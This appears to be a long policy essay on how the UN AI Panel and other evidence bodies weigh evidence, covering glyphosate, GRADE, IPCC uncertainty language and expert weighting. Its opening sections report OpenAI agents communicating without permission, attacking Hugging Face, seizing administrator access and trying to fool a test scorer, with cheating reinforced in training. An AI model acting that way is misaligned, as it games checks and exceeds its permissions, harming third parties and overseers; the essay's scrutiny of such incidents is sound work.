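Employees know what a company has left out of its reports, but they can lose their jobs for revealing it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

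The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job and that the stated problem was how Korbak did it. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. The dispute still matters for evaluators, because METR's August investigation drew on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. Staff who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably tell them less. SB 53's protection for safety staff who report serious dangers covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with the authority to deal with the danger. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR.

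### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The UN AI Panel had to rely on the evidence from these routes when it wrote its brief of 21 September 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems during tests on a difficult set of hacking tasks, some of which were probably impossible. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products.

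After the attack, Hugging Face reported that the intruder had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. On 29 July it published a technical timeline, from which Fortune (2026) reported the dates of the attack and the number of actions the agents took. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described events inside the company, from the first unauthorised messages in May to the discovery in July. METR established how many agents took part and investigated what they were trying to achieve. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that, based on METR's figures, the incident was much larger than people had believed.

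| Finding | Who supplied it | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials | Hugging Face | OpenAI's account broadly agrees |
| The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed | Hugging Face, as Fortune reported | METR studied the same period from OpenAI's records |
| About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues | METR's own count, from data that OpenAI supplied |
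| Agents had been communicating without permission since May | OpenAI | METR heard similar accounts from OpenAI staff but did not investigate |
| Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster by 19 July | OpenAI | Outside METR's scope |
| OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | OpenAI | Outside METR's scope |

The accounts differ, largely in emphasis, on why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main reason, though it also mentions the test's automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference affects what a company should fix, because hiding the answers better would stop agents from copying them but do little about an agent that already has an answer and is trying to disguise how it got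 it.

Some gaps remained after all three had published. OpenAI's report did not include the specific instructions its researchers gave the agents, as Forlini pointed out. Without them, readers cannot judge how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what they must not do. OpenAI says it worked with external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident. However, METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims.

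The Panel could not demand more information than the companies and METR had published. In its summary of the incident, the Panel presents the events of May and June and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems as facts, though METR had not examined either. OpenAI had little reason to invent such embarrassing events, so they almost certainly happened. But the Panel had no way to find out whether OpenAI had left out something worse.

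Beyond the incident itself, the Panel's main findings were that greater capability can help a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, find loopholes and conceal what it does, and that AI failures can cross company and national borders. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adds that AI safety may now be a question of collective security as well as company self-governance. In it, Bengio says that three conditions researchers had long warned about came together in the incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The Panel did not, however, predict a severe loss of control.

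METR and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August, which left the Panel less than four weeks to assess them. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reported that the Panel issued the brief unedited to have it ready for the General Assembly's High-level Week. The UN does not review the Panel's findings and the press release mentions no outside reviewers, so the Panel's members were probably the main check on the text. The Panel promises to post updated versions at the same link and to list the earlier ones, so critics can still get errors corrected and anyone can compare the versions. But news agencies reported the first version the day it came out, and far fewer people will read a correction.

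### Whether the Panel plays down human responsibility

Before the brief, Salvaggio (2026) had objected to the definition of AI in the Panel's preliminary report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He compares it with earlier official definitions. In 2019, the OECD described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with varying autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024. The Panel's definition mentions neither design nor objectives and describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argues that governments will use the Panel's assessment as a reference point, and that a definition that leaves out developers will make it easier to write policies that overlook them.

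He is right that developers are missing, but he overstates when he says that no human appears. In the next sentence, the Panel explains that AI systems learn from "human cultural traces" such as texts, images and code. The Panel therefore mentions people as a source of data and leaves out their role as designers, which is the omission he cares about.

The rest of the preliminary report is much clearer about who makes the decisions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that many choices about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". In its findings on information and democracy, it names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, a line that Salvaggio himself quotes with approval. The definition also has no legal force, so it would do the damage he fears only if governments copied it into their laws without the surrounding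 text.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, made a broader objection to the brief in October. They ask why the Panel chose a case about agents, since the incident looks to them like a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. In their view, the system "did exactly what it was built to do", because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, which made harmful shortcuts the logical result. They argue that the Panel shifts blame away from the company by treating this as a fault in the model.

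The Panel's own text partly answers the criticism that it ignores the company's role. The Panel treats neglected cybersecurity as the default interpretation of the incident, and it explains in the brief that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

But the critics are right about the Panel's emphasis. The Panel writes that basic cybersecurity practices "were overlooked" without saying who overlooked them, then calls the possible fault in training the graver concern. Tucker and colleagues also show that the Panel does not follow its own caution about language, for example when it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit the group. Another reason to be careful with such passages is that the Panel relied on METR's investigation for its account. Wijk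 and colleagues warn that the AI agents that analysed the transcripts for METR often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying and may have exaggerated how well those agents coordinated.

The claim that the system did exactly what OpenAI built it to do is less convincing. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had an answer the scorer would have accepted. The scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack on Hugging Face could not improve their results. OpenAI had not intended the agents to communicate either. Its training produced behaviour that the company did not want and failed to stop, so the problem lies with both the model and the company.

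OpenAI reports that during one training run, the rate of complex cheating rose and the training then reinforced it. It also reports that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. A regulator could hold OpenAI responsible for the training and for the missed warning without deciding whether an AI agent can have goals.

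The disagreement has practical consequences, because Tucker, Dignum and Ericson want governments to rely on corporate liability. They think the Panel favours technical fixes over this tried and tested legal remedy, which would let governments justify action without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. The Panel does discuss liability, calling it "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible". It adds that courts would face hard questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care and how to deal with losses too large for one firm to pay.

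Lawyers' views give some support to each side. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control AI systems, even when those systems act autonomously. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) still sees essential gaps in liability for the risks of AI agents, especially for model developers. The Panel's caution therefore seems reasonable, though uncertainty about the law is also a reason for governments to clarify it.

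Liability lawsuits could also produce evidence. A US court can order a company to hand over internal records relevant to a claim, such as the instructions missing from OpenAI's report, whereas METR and the Panel had to work with what OpenAI agreed to share. Someone would first have to sue, and the company could settle before any of those records became public.

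## Deciding which studies count

The UN AI Panel based its September brief on material published by two companies and one evaluator. On most questions, an evidence body has more studies to choose from, and its rules for choosing them can determine its conclusion before anyone weighs the evidence.

In 2015, two agencies disagreed about whether glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller and the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, could cause cancer. In March, IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November, EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, concluded in *Glyphosate* that it was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard".

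### Hazard and risk

The usual explanation is that IARC and EFSA answered different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm in some circumstances, while risk is the likelihood of harm at people's actual exposure. A tin of rat poison is always a hazard, but the risk depends on who can reach it. IARC identifies cancer hazards even when the risks appear low. David Coggon, a professor of occupational medicine, told the Science Media Centre that IARC asks whether a chemical might ever cause cancer, while EFSA mainly asks whether its approved uses are safe enough.

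The distinction does reconcile some verdicts. In 2016 a joint meeting of experts for the WHO and the UN's food agency could not exclude that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but thought it unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considered mainly residues in food when it found glyphosate "not likely to be carcinogenic", so its finding is of little use in judging the risk to a farm worker whose backpack sprayer leaks.

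But the distinction between hazard and risk doesn't explain why IARC and EFSA disagreed, because EFSA assessed both, and its conclusion on cancer was about hazard. EFSA (2015) also proposed the first limit on short-term intake of glyphosate, 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is a judgement about risk.

Scientists on both sides of the dispute think the agencies disagreed mainly for reasons other than the distinction between hazard and risk. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), who worked on the EU assessment and defend it in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, attribute the disagreement largely to the evidence each agency used and how it weighed that evidence. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), who criticise the EU assessment in *Conducting evaluations of evidence*, say that the distinction was not among the main reasons.

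### Published and unpublished studies

IARC relies on published research and uses company studies only if a regulator has published an account of them. EU regulators review published research but also receive the full reports of safety studies that manufacturers must carry out. Those studies follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules meant to make laboratory tests consistent and reliable. According to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, regulators usually give little or no weight to otherwise sound studies that don't follow these rules.

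The effect is clearest in tests of genotoxicity, damage to DNA that can lead to cancer. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted the results in each pool of evidence. He compared IARC with the EPA rather than EFSA, but noted that other regulators cite mostly the same company studies.

| What the test covered | Positive company tests | Positive published tests |
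|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | 0 of 43 (0%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |
| All, including glyphosate's main breakdown product | 1 of 95 (1%) | 89 of 122 (73%) |

Whether a reviewer finds that glyphosate damages DNA depends on which tests are counted, because most of the published tests found damage and almost none of the company tests did. IARC's main tables included 118 tests, 70% of them positive. By Benbrook's count, the EPA fully considered only 27 of those 118, partly because it concentrated on pure glyphosate and set aside tests of the weedkillers people actually spray.

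Part of the gap comes from the choice of test. More than half of the company tests looked for mutations in bacteria, which glyphosate almost never causes. The EPA requires only one such test, and the companies ran 51. Academics ran seven and put more effort into tests that measure DNA damage directly, where most results were positive. Both groups also tested for a particular kind of chromosome damage in live mammals, which allows a fairer comparison. The gap on those tests is narrower but still large. In Benbrook's figures for glyphosate and its products, 1 of 29 company tests of this kind was positive, against 9 of 19 published ones.

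Both pools of studies have biases. Company scientists sometimes classed a test as negative despite signs of damage, arguing that the dose was excessive or the route into the body irrelevant to people. Academics are less likely to publish a test that finds nothing. Tarazona and colleagues add that the positive results in live mammals came from injections at very high doses, some close to lethal, which can damage DNA simply by killing cells. Benbrook also has an interest in the matter because he has worked as a paid expert witness for people suing over Roundup.

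The two agencies had more evidence in common on tumours in animals. Both relied mainly on company studies, because only one published study had tested pure glyphosate for cancer in animals. That study found no significant increase. For the company studies, IARC used accounts that regulators had published in 1993 and 2004, while EFSA had the original reports. EFSA also had five valid studies that IARC did not consider because the regulators' accounts did not cover them. In this case IARC's rule excluded relevant evidence, most of it unfavourable to IARC's conclusion.

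The agencies also drew different conclusions from the same study. In one experiment, 4 of 50 male mice given the highest dose of glyphosate developed a cancer of the blood vessels, compared with none of the 150 given lower doses or no glyphosate. The result is statistically significant in a trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, but not in a direct comparison of the highest-dose and untreated groups. IARC counted the trend as evidence. The EU assessors discounted it, partly because the laboratory had previously seen similar rates in untreated mice.

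Chartres and colleagues object that requiring both tests to be significant makes it easier to miss a real effect, and that the EPA's own guidelines accept a significant result on either. Their group includes Kurt Straif, who ran IARC's classification programme, and Christopher Portier, the invited specialist at its glyphosate meeting, so it too is defending work that some of its members took part in. The choice of studies explains much of the disagreement about DNA damage, but less of that about tumours.

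### A published review that Monsanto helped to write

IARC's preference for published work should limit a company's influence over the evidence on its own products, but it can't exclude hidden influence. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, who concluded that Monsanto's herbicide Roundup poses no health risk to people. A lawsuit made the company's internal emails public in 2017. In one, an employee suggested that Monsanto write a new paper itself, and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

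The journal retracted the review in November 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Its editor objected that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the review without being named, and that it relied on unpublished Monsanto studies when other research on cancer existed. By then other papers had cited the review 614 times, which put it among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate. The editor said nobody had complained to him directly until two researchers wrote in July 2025.

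Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the review's acknowledgements disclosed Monsanto's involvement. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls on the journal to reverse the retraction.

The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, and regulators' conclusions do not depend on this one review. The EPA told The New Lede that it had considered more than 6,000 studies and would not use the review in its next assessment (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). Still, for 25 years the review would have met any rule that required only publication in a journal.

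The American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association, has a different complaint, that IARC refuses most unpublished studies yet gives its experts no guidance on how to judge study quality objectively and transparently. The industry would gain if IARC admitted more industry studies, but the Council is right that where a study appeared is a poor measure of its quality.

### Grading evidence in medicine

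Medical reviewers, including those at the WHO and Cochrane, widely use a system called GRADE to judge the quality of evidence. They collect the studies relevant to a question and rate how certain the combined evidence is for each outcome, such as deaths or side effects. They can keep a weak study and show how little it adds.

The starting level depends on the studies' design. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign treatments at random, starts at "high". Evidence from observational studies usually starts at "low", because people who take a treatment may differ in other ways from people who don't.

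Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem they find. They look for:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree without a good explanation
- patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from the ones in question
- too little data for a precise answer
- signs that unfavourable results went unpublished

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, usually because the effect is very large (at least a doubling or halving of the risk), the effect grows with the dose, or known biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

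The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. "Very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

GRADE makes reviewers write down each reason for trusting or doubting the evidence, so a critic can challenge a particular step. It would not have ended the glyphosate dispute, because reviewers can't grade a study they can't read, and two teams can disagree about whether a flaw is serious. It also has no separate penalty for company funding, which is a weakness because sponsored drug trials tend to favour the sponsor even when they pass the usual checks on their methods.

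### What the AI bodies accept as evidence

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has published no comparable rules. Its preliminary report has no methods section, and the panel states only that it "exercised full discretion over the inclusion of the content". The panel mentions more than 60 online meetings but doesn't explain how members searched for studies, what kinds they accepted or what they left out.

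Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the writing team and stages of review for the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, but they set no rule on which sources count. The 2025 edition at least put an asterisk beside references from AI companies, including preprints with half or more of their authors at such companies. This warned readers about those sources but did not exclude them.

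The Panel's reference list gives some idea of what it accepts. The Panel cites 11 of the first 40 entries as preprints, which are papers that researchers post without waiting for peer review. Another six are documents that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind published about their own models and policies. The Panel adds no mark to distinguish either kind from the other entries.

Excluding them would do a lot of damage. For example, the evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. The Panel lists this work twice, as a web post from March 2025 and as a conference paper dated 2026. By the Panel's own figures, that length has been doubling every four to seven months, so a body that waited for the conference paper would have relied on badly outdated figures.

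A more useful criterion would be whether outsiders can check a result. The Panel reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after Mozilla began using advanced AI models to find them. Mozilla published this figure itself, but Firefox's code is open, so other engineers can inspect the fixes. In the same list, the Panel gives a score of 83.1% for unreleased models on a test of hacking skill. Few outsiders could repeat that test, because the developers restricted access to the models. Requiring peer review would exclude both claims, while the Panel currently presents them side by side without comment.

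The Panel also cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs too, for the evidence dilemma and for its point about developers' goodwill. A minister who finds the same point in both documents could easily mistake it for two independent findings.

Some of the Panel's evidence would suit GRADE well. The Panel describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test. A reviewer would first rate this evidence "high", then probably lower the rating because results from one experiment in one country may not apply elsewhere. The Panel's evidence on employment would start at "low".

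### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The Panel cites two results on jobs, a 15% relative fall among young Americans in exposed occupations and near-zero effects in Denmark, and attributes the difference to institutions. If it is right, labour laws, unions or training could protect young workers, which matters a great deal to governments. But the two studies differ in much more than the country they cover, so institutions may not explain the difference.

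The US figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The Danish result comes from *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard.

| | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Records from the country's largest payroll software provider | Surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, linked to official employment records |
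| Workers | Results by age group; the fall is among those aged 22 to 25 | Workers of all ages in 11 exposed occupations |
| Period | Late 2022 to mid-2025 | Surveys in late 2023 and 2024 |
| Comparison | More exposed occupations with less exposed ones, allowing for changes at each firm | Mainly workers who adopted chatbots with workers who did not |
| Main outcome | Number of people employed | Earnings and hours |

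Age alone could account for much of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations held steady or grew. If people aged 22 to 25 held 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 15% fall in their employment would reduce the total by only 1.2%. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1%, so a loss of that size, spread over workers of all ages, would be close to the limit of what they could detect.

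The comparisons also have different weaknesses. If employers hire fewer graduates because they expect AI to do the work, comparing chatbot users with their colleagues may not reveal it, because the people affected never get the job. The Panel reports near-zero effects on hiring in Denmark, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for the youngest workers. In the US comparison, the effects of anything else that hit exposed occupations after 2022 can look like effects of AI, including higher interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out technology firms, so these other changes are probably not the whole explanation.

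The US data also run further into a period when AI models were improving quickly and more employers were using them. Danish employers might have been at an earlier stage of adoption.

Two further US studies from 2025 help to separate these explanations. Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger at Harvard compared US firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not, a method closer to the Danish one, and found that junior employment fell at the adopting firms, mainly because they hired fewer people. This suggests that comparing adopters with non-adopters can reveal losses among young workers, which gives the Panel's inference some support. But the Budget Lab at Yale looked at the whole US workforce and found no discernible disruption in the mix of occupations almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Broad measures therefore show little effect in the United States too, which fits the explanation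 that the Danish result differs mostly because it covers all ages.

The Panel also doesn't say which institutions it has in mind. Strict job protection is the obvious candidate, but Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily by European standards. To test the idea, researchers would need to use the same method to compare the same age groups over the same months in several countries whose institutions differ in known ways.

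Under GRADE, the evidence that AI has reduced employment among young Americans would probably stay at "low". A fall of 15% is far too small to count as a very large effect, though the fact that losses were concentrated in the most exposed jobs might support a higher rating. The claim about institutions should be rated "very low", since it depends on two observational studies that measured different things. Any conclusion about workers worldwide would be weaker still. The Panel warns that its economic evidence comes mostly from advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live.

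Near the end of its preliminary report, the Panel acknowledges that research so far "does not allow a clear conclusion" about how AI is affecting jobs. The evidence supports this statement much better than it supports the report's statement about institutions 27 pages earlier.

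## Stating agreement, doubt and dissent

In its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel attaches no number to "may", so one minister could reasonably take it to mean a 1% chance and another a 60% chance. Climate scientists faced the same problem decades ago, and the IPCC responded by giving its authors a fixed vocabulary for expressing uncertainty.

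### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors use one scale for how sure they are of a finding and another for how probable an outcome is. The current versions come from guidance that Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote for them in 2010.

The confidence scale combines two judgements. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. No formula sets the level, but confidence is highest when evidence is robust and agreement is high, and lowest when evidence is limited and agreement is low.

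The likelihood scale has numbers.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors can also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for a probability of 95–100%. They normally state a likelihood only when they have fairly high confidence in the finding.

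Fixed terms for likelihood let readers follow how a judgement changes from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it called it "extremely likely" that human influence was the main cause. In 2021 it stopped using the likelihood scale for the basic finding and called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

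Authors can also misuse the scales. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which represents the world's science academies, reviewed the IPCC and criticised authors for assigning high confidence to vague statements with little evidence. Authors can easily be confident that something "may" happen, because almost no observation could prove the statement wrong. The UN AI Panel would therefore gain little by adding confidence labels to its present wording unless it first said what might happen, to which systems and by when.

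Applied to claims that specific, the scales would distinguish between findings that the Panel now presents in much the same tone. Several research groups have observed AI models recognising tests, so that finding might be given high confidence. There is much less evidence for a forecast that people will lose control of AI agents within ten years, and experts disagree about it. IPCC authors would probably give it low confidence and no likelihood term. The Panel did something similar in September when it declined to estimate the probability, but a label would also have shown whether the problem was thin evidence, disagreement or both.

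### How readers understand the words

David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por tested whether readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms as intended in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They asked 223 volunteers in Illinois what probability each of 13 sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

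The volunteers took "very likely" to mean something less probable than the IPCC intended, and "very unlikely" to mean something more probable. Their interpretations also varied widely, partly according to their politics and their views on climate change. Printing the numerical probabilities in the sentence brought their interpretations closer to the official definitions and to one another, and this helped people of all political views.

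Budescu, Por, Broomell and Michael Smithson repeated the comparison in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), with 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Some participants had the table of definitions and others had the numbers in the text. The results were very similar everywhere. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions, and putting the numbers in the text reduced this error but did not remove it. This matters for a UN panel, whose reports go to 193 governments in translation.

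Psychologists such as Adam Harris and Adam Corner have found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome it describes is worse. If a panel called human extinction "very unlikely" and meant a chance below 10%, many readers would probably infer a higher probability, both because the outcome is so severe and because they interpret extreme terms as closer to 50%. Writing "very unlikely (less than 10%)" would prevent some of this misreading with almost no effort. The range would still be very wide, and a 9% chance of extinction calls for different policies from a 0.01% chance.

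### Weighting experts by their answers

Evidence bodies often have to ask experts for numerical estimates of likelihood. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity protects junior members from the influence of famous colleagues, but it doesn't show whose judgement is better.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed a way to test experts' judgement in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). His method mixes the questions of interest with "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not, and gives more weight to experts who do well on the seed questions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes this kind of performance weighting as now standard in high-stakes fields, and its examples include work for the US nuclear regulator.

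For each question, an expert gives three values. The expert should think the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. The three values form four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

The calibration score measures how well the results fit. Let N be the number of seed questions, p the expected share of answers in each band and s the actual share. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds

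2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four bands. The sum is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. Roughly speaking, the score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

With 20 seed questions, the expected pattern is 1, 9, 9 and 1. The table compares an expert who matches it with three who don't.

| True answers in each band | 2N × sum | Calibration score |
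|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |

The last expert is badly overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. The sum for this expert is 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 0.5 × ln(0.25/0.45), or about 0.51, and multiplying by 40 gives 20.4. A chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds that value about 14 times in 100,000.

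The expert in the third row gave ranges wide enough to contain every answer and still got a respectable calibration score of 0.24. Anyone could do this with uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added a second score for informativeness, which rises as an expert's ranges narrow. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Calibration affects the weight more, because it can vary by a factor of thousands while informativeness usually varies much less. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

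In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weights on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and tested the pooled forecast on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. On a measure that combined calibration and informativeness, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

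The advantage came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration was worse, at about 75% of the equal-weight value. A government that mainly fears being surprised by an extreme event might reasonably prefer the wider, better calibrated forecast. Cooke was also testing his own method. Every test question had a known answer, so the study can't show that the same experts do well on questions that nobody can check for decades.

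### The shortage of known answers about future AI

That last weakness is serious for AI. Good seed questions resemble the question of interest and have answers that organisers can soon check. A glaciologist can estimate an ice measurement that a colleague is about to publish, which takes similar knowledge to estimating future melting. AI researchers can forecast benchmark scores, which change fast enough to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. The UN AI Panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. But skill at predicting test scores may not carry over to predicting whether AI agents will escape human control. That also depends on how companies train and guard the agents, and organisers have no past cases to ask about.

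Another difficulty is that company employees may know the results of unreleased models, which would earn them a high weight through access rather than judgement. That weight would give their employers more influence over forecasts of how dangerous their own products are.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how experts can err without seed questions. In the study, experts estimated how much AI would help criminals, including in ransomware attacks. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One expert ignored the baseline for a quantity and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, which implied that a model able to solve the hardest task would help criminals no more than one able to solve only the easiest.

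The study judged experts partly by whether they gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's consensus. This is a sensible check on consistency, but it treats the consensus as the truth. If everyone else shares the same mistake, an expert who avoids it will look wrong, and will be judged more harshly for giving a narrow range.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to AI models instead of people. It reported that the weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and resistance to unreliable models, and worked without a large set of seed questions. This helps with questions that already have answers, but it doesn't provide such questions about the future of AI.

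The UN AI Panel relied on an expert forecast for one subject, the economy. It cites a survey that asked economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) about total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In the main text, the Panel reports the median forecast, about 1.2% a year by 2030, as AI's contribution to productivity in the United States. In a footnote, it describes the same figure as productivity growth, which would include growth from other causes. The two descriptions imply very different effects of AI, and a reader can't tell from the report which is right.

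The survey is most useful for showing where experts disagree. The experts also gave forecasts for set scenarios of AI progress, and the Panel notes that the vast majority of their disagreement remained within each scenario. Even when told to assume the same rapid progress in AI, they expected different economic results. Yet according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the report's launch on 1 July, Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, told reporters that economists typically reach different conclusions because they expect AI to develop differently. The survey is better evidence than his remark. If the survey is right, better forecasts of AI capabilities would resolve little of the disagreement about growth, and governments would learn more from research on how companies and workers adopt AI.

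### Whether consensus understates danger

A panel that must agree on its text may leave out the most alarming possibilities because they are the hardest to agree on. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made this charge against the IPCC in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). In its report that year, the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica in future, because existing models could not represent it. The IPCC stated the omission and gave a rough allowance of 10 to 20 centimetres for part of the effect. But people remembered the headline range, and its upper end was lower than the 88 centimetres in the 2001 report, although scientists had become more worried about the ice since then.

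Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty, including poorly understood processes, more than they needed consensus. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall later used Cooke's method to supply some of what the models had missed. In 2013 they reported that ice-sheet experts put the ice sheets' median contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 at 29 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 84. Coastal planners could use these estimates despite the uncertainty.

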